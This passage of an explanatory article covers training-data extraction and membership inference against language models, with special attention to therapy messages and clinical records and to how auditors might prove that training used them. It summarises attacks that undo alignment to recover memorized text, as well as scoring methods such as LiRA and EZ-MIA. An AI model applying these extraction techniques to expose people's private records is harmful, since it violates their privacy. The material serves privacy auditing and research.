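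To confirm that these were training data, they combined four large public datasets, mostly web text, into a nine-terabyte collection. They counted an output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in the collection. They chose this length after checking recent news articles against one of the datasets and finding no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. A 50-token match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, though it doesn't show which copy of the text OpenAI used.

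The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 of them on the web, but the collection contained only 70. They estimated that doubling the collection would have revealed about 20% more memorized text, assuming the new data resembled what they already had.

That assumption fails for private records. If ChatGPT had reproduced part of a therapy transcript that was never online, searching more web text would not have confirmed it. The transcript would have been among the 344 outputs that the hand search couldn't match, along with everything the model had made up. Counts made this way are lower bounds for any kind of data, but the shortfall is probably largest for data from apps, brokers and hospitals.

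Repetition makes the undercount worse for clinical notes. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in the corpus, and such text is usually also easier to find on the web, which gave Nasr and colleagues some confidence in their method. But doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a patient's history may appear many times in a hospital's files and nowhere online. A model trained on those files could easily memorize the history, and a web search would not find it.

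The same uncertainty affects personal details. Researchers found matches in their collection for 85.8% of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain such details. The details in the rest may have been invented, or they may have been real but never public. An app or hospital could help by searching a model's outputs for its own records, without giving the records to the auditor. But the auditor would first have to know which organization to approach.

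### Extraction from commercial models

A follow-up to the 2023 result, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr et al.), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. The attacks undo alignment, the training that makes a model behave like a helpful assistant.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models available in 2025. They recovered nearly the whole text in a few cases, but 10% or less in most experiments. They could confirm a match by comparing the output with a published copy. Famous books are also easier for models to memorize because so many copies and quotations are online. An auditor looking for one client's messages would usually have neither advantage.

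A chatbot that fails to reproduce its training data when tested may also still have memorized it. Nasr and colleagues gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages that it had already reproduced, and it completed only 3.5% of them. A less conversational version of the model completed 75%. Alignment had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it. An outside auditor with access only to the chatbot could easily have concluded that the model had memorized little.

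### Partial memorization

An exact-match test counts a passage as not reproduced if the model gets even one token wrong. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), give the example of an identity number that a model reproduces except for one or two digits. Their measure, k, is how many of the next n tokens of a training text are not the model's top choice, given the real text before each one. An exact match has k = 0.

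They measured k for the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages with Pythia-6.9B, another open model with a public corpus. k was zero for 10.5% of the passages, and one or two for a further 18.7%. They recovered some of the passages with one or two wrong tokens by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model from the same family, and favoring tokens to which the larger model gave an unusually high probability.

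Chen and Shokri call the other 89.5% of the passages partially memorized, which seems too broad. The figure includes passages where most of the ten tokens were wrong, and a capable model will get a few tokens right in text it has never seen. Ten tokens is also the length at which Cooper and colleagues found so many false matches. Near misses still matter, though. When Cooper and colleagues allowed differences of up to five tokens, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could extract within 100,000 tries rose from about 12% to 19%.

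A near-exact copy can harm a patient as much as an exact one, since a reader can still understand a diagnosis when the drug name next to it is misspelled. But looser matching makes coincidental matches more likely, and calculating k requires the real text.

### Models trained on health records

The best evidence about health records comes from researchers who had the training corpus. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifying details. Across 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, which the researchers checked against the original notes. Most were dates or ages, but 901 were names. A manual review of 200 of the responses found 30 identifiers that the detection software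 had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use.

The researchers also ran the original model without this fine-tuning. When the prompt contained 500 tokens of a record, 28% of responses had a 30-token match after fine-tuning, compared with 7% before. Much medical language is standard, so some matches would occur anyway.

A provenance gap can spoil this kind of comparison. The same study found that Meditron, a medical model built on Llama 2, reproduced abstracts from the MEDLINE database no more often than Llama 2 did. The researchers suspect that Meta had trained Llama 2 on the abstracts, but its corpus isn't public. If so, Llama 2 isn't a valid baseline for how often a model would reproduce the abstracts without having seen them.

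Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested how much a stranger would need to know about a patient to get a language model trained on the patient's notes to reveal more. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. All the patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV, and the notes included their names.

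The researchers then had the model write notes about particular patients. When they supplied only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, about 5% of a typical generated note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens. When they supplied the details in an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the doctor, the practice and the visit date), 96% of the generated notes contained at least one such match. The notes with matches drew on nearly three of the patient's real notes on average, so one reminder could expose years of records.

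To separate memorization from inference, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. Given only the acquaintance's facts, the model identified diagnoses no better for the training patients than for the others. Given the appointment details, its AUC for HIV was 0.82 for training patients and about 0.5, the level of chance, for the others. For abortion, the AUCs were 0.91 and about 0.62. These results cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

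Many of the exact matches revealed nothing about the patient. Template language, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, made up 36% of the matching tokens in the appointment test. Counting every match as a leak would therefore exaggerate the harm, but an audit limited to exact matches would also miss a diagnosis that the model had paraphrased.

The leak rates probably don't apply to a typical medical chatbot, because the researchers didn't remove names, trained on the notes three times, and tested the model without any alignment. But the experiment is strong evidence that a model can disclose a particular patient's diagnosis because it trained on her records. The researchers needed a list of whose notes were in the corpus to form the two groups, so an auditor without one couldn't have run the experiment.

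### Four sources of a true fact

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a woman named Anna takes lithium, and she does. It may have memorized this from her medical notes. It may have inferred it from something in the conversation, such as a remark that Anna has bipolar disorder and needs regular blood tests. If the chatbot has a search tool, it may have found this on her blog. Or it may have invented a plausible detail that happened to be true.

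A model can appear to have memorized data that it inferred from the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether multilingual models would reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their public training corpus. Most successes came from prompts that already contained much of the answer. Given a person's name, a model could often construct a Gmail address by joining the first and last names, and it could do the same for people who weren't in the corpus. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, successes almost disappeared.

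They conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the leakage of personal details. This seems right for guessable addresses, but their method may undercount memorization, because a model can memorize an address that is also easy to guess. Their models were also fairly old and small (at most 13 billion parameters), so the results don't rule out what Ronaghi and colleagues found.

Medical inference is harder to judge because health models are often meant to make such inferences. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which the researchers considered reasonable. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this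 for further tests because nothing in the prompt clearly suggested it, though the model could still have inferred it, since heavy drinkers are more likely to fall.

A model can guess some facts correctly more easily than others. In Ronaghi and colleagues' training data, 66% of patients had anxiety, so a model that guessed anxiety for everyone would be right about two-thirds of the time. Nasr and colleagues extracted an exact bitcoin address, a long random string that no model could plausibly guess. Phone numbers fall in between. When Luo and colleagues prompted models to list contact details without naming anyone, fewer than 1% were real, and some of those may have been chance matches among a huge number of guesses.

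### Evidence and remedies

The auditor needs different records to identify each source, and the developer needs a different fix.

| Source of the fact | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Anna's notes are in the corpus, and the model does worse with similar people whose notes aren't | Retrain without the notes, or filter the outputs |
| Inference from context | The clues are in the conversation, and the model draws the same conclusion about people outside the corpus | Limit guesses about sensitive traits |
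| Retrieval by a search tool | The chatbot's log shows that it opened a page containing the fact | Remove the page, or restrict what the tool can search |
| Lucky invention | The fact is not in the corpus, the conversation or the log, and the model often makes similar false claims | Train the model to decline when it has no source |

A developer who picks the wrong remedy may spend a lot of money without fixing the problem. Retraining without Anna's notes won't stop a chatbot from reading her blog or inferring her medication from her symptoms. Taking down the blog won't affect a model that has already memorized a copy. If the chatbot guessed correctly, the developer has no record to delete, but the answer still exposes Anna to anyone who believes it.

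Retrieval is the easiest source to check, if the company keeps logs. The auditor can also turn off the search tool and repeat the question. If the chatbot can no longer answer, it probably got the fact from the search. If it still answers, the fact may be both online and in the corpus, and the auditor has to check both. The conversation log should show whether the user supplied clues, though the auditor also needs any uploaded files and anything the chatbot saved from earlier chats.

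Recall and lucky guesses are the hardest to tell apart without the corpus, because the auditor may find no source for the fact in either case. Repeated sampling can help. If nearly all of a model's answers about Anna mention lithium, but its answers about invented people with the same diagnosis mention various other drugs, it is probably not guessing at random. But it may have learned about her from the blog, a broker's file or the clinic's notes, and the auditor would need a record of the corpus's contents to tell which one the developer has to remove.

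## How membership inference works and how well it performs

If a model could have learned Anna's medication from her blog, a broker's file or her clinic's notes, an auditor who has copies of all three can test whether each one was in the training corpus. The auditor uses the behavior of model M to compute a score s(x; M) for each text x, and declares the text a member of the corpus if s(x; M) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more members. Researchers usually call these tests "attacks" because a stranger could use one to find out whether someone's record was in a medical dataset.

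The simplest test treats a low loss as evidence of membership. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on an image classifier that they had trained on half of a collection of 50,000 images. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, which is no better than guessing. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. The test could therefore identify some non-members reliably, but not members, because a low loss often means only that an image is easy to classify.

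### Shadow models

To tell an easy record from a member, the auditor needs to know how a model's behavior differs between records it trained on and records it didn't. They can't learn this from the target model, since they don't know what it trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, proposed learning it from "shadow models", which the auditor trains to imitate the target:

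1. The auditor gathers data similar to the target's training data, or generates some by querying the target.
2. They train several shadow models on parts of this data, in the same way that the developer trained the target.
3. They query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it didn't, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. They train another model, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
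5. They query the target with the suspect record and give its output to the attack model, which estimates the probability of membership.

The target model only has to return its probability for each possible answer, but the auditor must also know what type of model it is and how the developer trained it, or be able to use the same commercial training service. The test was more than 70% accurate on models trained on records of Texas hospital stays.

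### The likelihood ratio test

Carlini and colleagues use shadow models to judge each record by its own standard. The auditor trains many of them, half with the suspect record in their training data and half without it. They then fit one bell curve to the scores from the first group and another to the scores from the second, and calculate how well the target's score fits each curve:

Λ = p(target's score, if the record is a member) / p(target's score, if it is a non-member)

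Suppose shadow models trained on a client's message about her divorce have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and shadow models not trained on it have an average loss of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For "how have you been sleeping?", the averages might be 1.00 and 1.05, with the same standard deviation. A target loss of 1.0 then gives a ratio of only about 1.03, even though the loss is much lower than for the first message.

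The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test finds more members at a given false positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. Nobody can calculate that ratio for a large model, so the practical test, LiRA, approximates it. Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.4% of the members for one set of image classifiers and 1.4% for a small language model, while the loss test found 0.0% and 0.1%.

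They chose such a low false positive rate because an average can hide serious leaks. A test that identified one member in a thousand with certainty and did no better than chance on everyone else would have an AUC barely above 0.5, but it would completely expose the people it identified.

LiRA is still widely regarded as the best test of its kind at very low false positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). Tests that use a model's weights do only slightly better than those that use its outputs. However, LiRA requires shadow models trained on data that resembles the target's corpus, and an auditor running the test because that corpus is undisclosed may not know what data to use. Pre-training even one large language model can also cost more than the rest of an audit. A cheaper version of LiRA uses only shadow models that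 haven't trained on the suspect record, so the auditor can train them once and reuse them for every record, with slightly worse results.

### Cheaper scores for language models

Most tests on large language models correct the loss in a simpler way, without shadow models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for five common scores. In the table, L(x) is the audited model's loss on text x.

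| Score | Formula | Evidence of membership | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Low | Token probabilities |
| Reference | L(x) − loss of a second model on x | Low | Token probabilities from both models |
| Zlib | L(x) / compressed size of x | Low | Token probabilities |
| Neighborhood | L(x) − average loss on slightly altered copies of x | Low | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% | Average of log p over the k% least probable tokens | High | Token probabilities |

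Zlib is an ordinary compression program. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, and dividing by that size raises the score, so the test is less likely to misclassify repetitive text as a member.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Min-K% test. It assumes that text from outside the training corpus usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that text from the corpus contains fewer of them. The researchers found that k = 20 worked best. For a message of ten tokens, the test would use only the two least probable, perhaps a pet's name and an unusual verb. If their probabilities are 1/64 and 1/16, the base-2 logarithms are −6 and −4, and the score is their average, −5.

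*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to mistake text made of common words for training data. A later version, Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with the model's probabilities for every other token in its vocabulary. Closed models don't provide all these probabilities. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses them. Its score subtracts a multiple of the model's average uncertainty from the loss, so a low loss is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data where many different words could have come next.

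If a chatbot returns only text, the auditor can't calculate any of these scores but can still use the test from Hallinan and colleagues, which measures how closely a model's continuations of a text match the real ending. The test reached an AUC of 0.64 on one version of GPT-3.5, but newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

### Results when members and non-members match

The AUC of 0.64 comes from WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles that Shi, Ajith and colleagues built to test Min-K%. They used 394 articles from before 2017 as members and 394 about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The older models they tested can't have trained on the newer articles. But the newer articles also cover different events, so a test may separate the two groups by subject or vocabulary instead of by membership. This kind of systematic difference between datasets is called distribution shift.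 Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, and it isn't clear how much of that came from membership. Ke and colleagues report small improvements over earlier tests, but they too used datasets split by date.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried to remove these differences. They used the OLMo 2 models because the training corpus is public, which let them confirm which texts were members. They drew non-members from the same sources and excluded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the corpus. They then selected members with a similar vocabulary and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality. They also trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, without the language model. Its AUC was within about 0.02 of 0.5 for every type of text, so little difference in vocabulary remained.

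The best of the 18 tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, tied for first with a test that learns from labeled examples of members and non-members. The 15 tests that don't need such examples averaged 0.58. On pre-training data alone, the best average was about 0.61.

The tests' performance depended heavily on the type of text. On two sets of short mathematics problems, the more effective tests averaged AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90. On two sets of chatbot conversations, which are probably the closest to counselling messages, they averaged 0.62 and 0.50. An auditor who chose a test because it worked well on mathematics could find that it works much less well on therapy sessions.

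The researchers repeated the experiment with members chosen at random instead of matched to the non-members. This changed one test's AUC by 0.42. It could make a test look better or worse. On web pages about mathematics, the loss test's AUC rose by 0.29 and the zlib test's fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for distribution shift by subtracting a fixed amount from a published score.

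*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched the groups in a different way. It took copies of Pythia models saved partway through training, and used the texts each model had already processed as members and the texts it hadn't reached yet as non-members. Developers usually shuffle the training corpus, so the two groups should be similar. Six tests on models of five sizes had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

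The largest of those models had 2.8 billion parameters, while the largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion. In *OLMo-Detect*, the average AUC rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters. But neither study supports using these low-compute scores to decide whether a single ordinary web page was in a pre-training corpus.

### Strong tests with thousands of models

These results could mean that the scores that need little compute are poor, or that pre-training leaves little evidence of any single text for a test to find. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this by running LiRA at a scale for which few auditors have the compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. They knew exactly what data the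 target had trained on and how it had been trained, and usually used 128 shadow models for each test.

When the models processed each text once, as is common in pre-training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so pre-training leaves some evidence of membership. But the test was far from reliable, even with nearly ideal access. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members, compared with half of all candidates.

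Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many members, the test had close to a 50% chance of identifying them correctly, so a different random order of the training data could reverse the verdict. This is a serious problem for a client who wants to know about one message, even if the test does fairly well on average.

A membership test can detect texts that the model would almost never reproduce. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 members would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

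### Why pre-training data is hard to detect

Duan and colleagues tested the five scores in the table on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC was above 0.6 except on computer code. They attribute the low AUCs to how developers pre-train models and to how much ordinary texts overlap.

Developers typically make about one pass through a pre-training corpus, so a model has little opportunity to fit any particular text. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 on the first and 0.744 on the second. On a larger model trained for ten passes over the data, it was 0.797.

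Corpus size also matters because a model trained on more text relies more on patterns that also apply to text outside the corpus, so the difference between members and non-members shrinks. Duan and colleagues found that their tests improved quickly early in training and then gradually got worse. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones. If a developer shuffled a patient's posts into a large corpus, a test's result may depend partly on where each post fell in the training order.

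Many non-members contain passages that also appear in the training data. Duan and colleagues broke non-members into seven-word sequences and searched for each one in Pythia's training data. On average, they found 32.5% of the sequences from Wikipedia articles and 41.0% of those from biomedical papers. A model may therefore have trained on much of a text without having trained on the text itself. Clinical notes probably have the same problem because they contain copied passages.

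Tests can also fail to recognize slightly altered training texts. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in members, the tests classified the results as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. Researchers corrected the grammar of questions sent to HealthCareMagic before training on them, so a patient who tests her original question might get a negative result. That would be right under a strict definition of membership, but the corpus still contained her symptoms, which are probably what she cares about.

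Researchers can make the tests look better by excluding non-members that overlap with the corpus. When Duan and colleagues excluded biomedical papers that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the corpus, Min-K%'s AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They warn that this filtering itself creates a distribution shift, because the remaining papers are unusually different from the training data. The scores in *OLMo-Detect* may be somewhat too high for the same reason, although matching the vocabulary should have limited the effect.

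### Fine-tuned models

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuning data, because developers often make several passes over a much smaller dataset. The auditor may also be able to get the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and measure what fine-tuning changed.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, do this with a test called EZ-MIA. It uses only the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top choice for the next token is wrong. Where the model already predicts the right token, training on the text changes little. Where it predicts the wrong one, training pushes up the probability of the right token, often without making it the top choice. At each of these positions t, the test calculates

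δ(t) = log p(correct token, fine-tuned model) − log p(correct token, base model)

The score is P/N, where P is the total size of the increases and N is the total size of the decreases. A message with increases of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 and one decrease of 1.0 has a score of 3. The test needs one run of each model and no further training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and tested it with another 10,000 from the same source. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA found 14.0% of the members, while the best earlier method found 1.8%. EZ-MIA's AUC was 0.984.

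The fine-tuning method affected the results even more than the choice of test. Developers can adjust all of a model's parameters, or they can use LoRA, which requires less computation because it trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on news articles, EZ-MIA identified 98.1% of members after full fine-tuning but only 4.3% after LoRA, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An auditor who finds no members in a LoRA model therefore has much weaker grounds for clearing the developer than one who finds none in a fully fine-tuned model.

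EZ-MIA also performed worse with more training data. On another model, its AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000. Talkspace has about 140 million messages, so if it fine-tuned its chatbot on even a small part of them, the test could be much less effective than in the headline result. The test may also be more likely to wrongly flag short messages. In an experiment with texts of varying length, the non-members it flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members overall.

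To use EZ-MIA on a counselling chatbot, the auditor would need the chatbot's token probabilities and the right base model, which the company may not have named. In one experiment, replacing the true base model with a smaller one lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.789. Ilić and colleagues describe pre-training data as an open challenge for their method, so the test wouldn't help much with messages that reached the base model through a web crawl.

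### How many flagged records are members

Even a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can flag mostly non-members if members are rare. Suppose an auditor checks a million records with a test that performs as EZ-MIA did on GPT-2. The table compares the results when 1,000 of the records are members and when half are.

| | 1,000 members | 500,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (14.0%) | 140 | 70,000 |
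| Non-members flagged (0.1%) | 999 | 500 |
| Total flagged | 1,139 | 70,500 |
| Precision | 12% | 99% |

If π is the share of candidate records that are members, then

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 14.0 / 0.1 = 140. In the first case, the odds rise from 1:999 to 140:999. The best earlier method would multiply them by about 18, for a precision of under 2%. In *CheckMIABench*, the tests flagged between 0.6% and 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, so a flag would multiply the odds by at most 2.5 and could lower them.

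The auditor can't get π from a single record's score. If the developer's files show that it fine-tuned on a random half of the app's messages, the auditor can trust nearly every flag. If the files list only "web crawl", the corpus might contain a few stray messages or none, and the same flag is very weak evidence that a message was in the training data.

The total number of flags can partly make up for a missing record. An auditor who gets 70,500 flags, when chance alone would produce roughly 1,000, has good reason to think that the developer used a large share of the messages. A total of 1,139 is much harder to interpret, because it fits both a corpus with 1,000 of the messages and a corpus with none of them and a false positive rate of 0.114% instead of 0.1%. To tell these apart, the auditor would need to know the test's false positive rate on this particular model to within about a hundredth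 of a percentage point.

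## When a membership test can count as evidence

An auditor who uses a membership test to accuse a developer of training on particular data has to show that the test rarely flags models that weren't trained on that data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't show this for a commercial model, however good the test is, because they can't find out how the model would have behaved without the data. The paper also describes three tests that avoid this problem, but two of them work only if someone prepared the data before the developer trained on it.

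### How the model would have behaved without the data

Suppose a client of a counselling app takes a developer to court and shows that its model has an unusually low loss on her messages. The developer answers that the loss would have been just as low if the model hadn't been trained on them. To settle this, the court would need to compare the real model with one that the developer had trained in the same way on everything except her messages.

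Zhang and colleagues make this comparison precise by imagining that the developer collects the messages and then flips a coin. If it lands heads, the developer trains on everything, and if it lands tails, the developer removes the messages first. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags a model trained without the messages. To measure it, someone would have to train many such models and count how many the test flags. Researchers can do this with their own small models, but an outsider can't do it with a commercial model because they know neither the rest of the corpus nor the exact training method, and retraining would cost far too much.

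A membership test's false positive rate on other texts that the model never trained on can differ from its rate for the text in dispute. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain message would still, by chance, produce a model with a low loss on it. A test that treats a low loss as proof of membership then has a false positive rate of 50% for that message. An auditor who tries the test on thousands of other non-members, all with high losses, would report a rate of zero.

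Ilić and colleagues report results at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which they measured on models they had fine-tuned themselves. A court can't infer from a published error rate like this how often the test would be wrong about another company's chatbot.

### Texts written after training

Many researchers have estimated the false positive rate with texts written after the model's training ended, but distribution shift makes these a poor stand-in for older texts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this problem is by building "blind" tests, which guess membership from the text alone. On WikiMIA, the set of older and newer Wikipedia articles, one blind test looked for the latest date in each text and guessed "member" if it was before 2023. It found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while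 the best published membership test, which used a model, found 43.2%. A classifier that counted words did far better than either.

The table shows this classifier's result and four others. ArXiv is an online archive of scientific papers, Project Gutenberg is a library of free e-books, and LAION-MI consists of image captions.

| Dataset | What the blind test used | False positive rate | Members found by best membership test | Members found blind |
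|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Word counts | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Rare words and phrases | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| ArXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | Years of cited papers | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | Rare words and phrases | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | Rare words | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

These results show that a good score on these datasets is no evidence that a test detects training, since a test can get one without using the model being tested. They don't prove that the membership tests detect nothing, for two reasons. Some of the comparisons are approximate, because the original Gutenberg and arXiv datasets weren't public and Das and colleagues had to recreate them. Most of the blind tests also learned from labeled examples of members and non-members, which many membership tests don't get.

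Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, looked at which words distinguished the newer texts from the older ones. For WikiMIA they were mostly years, and a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.99. The makers of the Gutenberg dataset had matched the books' original publication dates, but the distinguishing words still included "ebook" and "online", which came from standard notices that the library had changed over time. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the notices, the AUC was still 0.89. An app's messages could easily contain similar clues, such as the name of a new drug or a greeting that the company added to its template last year.

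Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* that a membership test can falsely implicate a developer when the texts being compared come from different periods. They compared Wikipedia text that the developers of the Pythia models had held back from training with Wikipedia articles from after 2023. Neither group was in the training corpus, but the Min-K% test still separated them with an AUC of about 0.7, as if the older text had been training data.

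### Matched non-members

Researchers have tried to fix this by choosing non-members that resemble the suspect texts as closely as possible. One method takes suspect texts from just before the model's training cutoff and non-members from just after it. In the arXiv comparison of February with March 2023, this removed most but not all of the difference. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference template.

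Even if the two groups match, Zhang and colleagues point out that this method can only test texts from around the cutoff, so it can't help a client who wrote to her therapist three years earlier. Developers also sometimes update a model without changing its official cutoff, so some supposed non-members may be members. And a developer with a cutoff of February 2023 may have collected its scientific papers in 2022. None of the suspect texts from February would then be in the corpus, and the auditor would find nothing even if the developer had used thousands of older papers from the same source.

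Another method filters the texts until a simple classifier can't tell members from non-members. LAION-MI used this method, and its two groups looked alike on average. The blind test still found 8.9% of members because it relied on unusual captions, which may not show in an average. This matters for evidence because an accusation usually relies on the most extreme scores.

Filtering can also create a difference between members and non-members. Duan and colleagues warned of this when they removed biomedical papers that overlapped with the corpus. Meeus and colleagues ran a word-counting classifier on the same kind of filtered papers. Without querying any model, it got an AUC of 0.783, almost as high as Min-K%'s. On the unfiltered papers, it did no better than guessing.

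### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues proposed using text that the owner had kept private. They called their method dataset inference, because it tests a whole collection instead of one text. An author who suspects a developer gathers published passages and unpublished drafts of similar work. A trusted third party, such as a court's expert, gets access to the model's loss and runs the test:

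1. They split both the published passages and the drafts into two halves.
2. They score the first halves with many different membership tests.
3. They train a simple model to learn which scores best separate published passages from drafts.
4. They apply that model to the second halves, and use a statistical test to check whether the published passages look more like training data than the drafts do.

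Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pile, a public corpus used to train Pythia. The Pile's makers had set aside some of its text at random. With about 1,000 passages, the method distinguished the training text from the held-back text for every type of source, with p-values below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the developer did not train on the text, so a threshold of 0.1 would wrongly accuse one in ten such developers. When both groups of passages came from the held-back text, all the p-values were above 0.5.

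The Pile's makers split their text at random, but authors don't choose between drafts and final versions at random. A final version is usually more polished, so a model may predict it more easily even without having trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that publishing a text changes other texts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt from the books before training. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

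This objection is strong for famous books and much weaker for private health data. Hardly anyone writes about a client's messages to her therapist, unless the messages come out in a lawsuit. The difficulty with private data is finding a fair comparison group, because a client doesn't usually have a second set of messages that she might equally well have sent.

### Drawing a string at random

In all these methods, the auditor tries to find texts that could just as easily have been in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues suggest creating them instead. The data's owner makes a list of N candidate strings, draws one at random, and puts only that one in the data. When a developer releases a model, the owner calculates the model's loss on each candidate and ranks the candidates from lowest loss to highest. If the drawn string is among the first k, the owner accuses the developer of training on the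 data.

The false positive rate of this test has a simple limit. Take any model whose developer didn't train it on the drawn string. The model's losses put the N candidates in some order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. Nothing in the model's training depended on which candidate the owner drew, so the drawn string is equally likely to be any of the N. Therefore

false positive rate ≤ k/N

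The argument works for every such model, so the owner doesn't need to know the corpus or the training method. The model may have oddly low losses on some of the strings, but the owner is unlikely to have drawn one of them.

Suppose a counselling company generates 1,000 random codes, draws one, and puts it in the file of a fictitious client. It decides in advance to accuse a developer if the code's loss is among the 10 lowest, which gives a false positive rate of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If the code has the seventh-lowest loss, the result counts as evidence. Requiring the code to rank first would have limited the false positive rate to at most 0.1%, but the company would have missed this case.

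The limit applies to one test of one model. If the company tests 50 innocent developers' models with k = 10, the chance of at least one false accusation could be about 39%. Planting more codes makes the evidence stronger. If the company plants ten codes, each drawn from its own list of 1,000, an innocent developer's model would rank three or more of them in the top 10 less than once in 8,000 tests.

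A test with a low false positive rate can still miss a guilty developer. If the model learned nothing from the code, the code will rank in the top 10 only about 1% of the time. The company also has to prove that it drew the code at random before training, because otherwise it could look at the ranking first and then claim to have planted the top-ranked code. For proof, it could deposit the list and the drawn code with a third party, creating a small provenance record without the developer's help.

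### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

A canary is a random string that someone plants in data for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding one in a web page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. It should be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it elsewhere.

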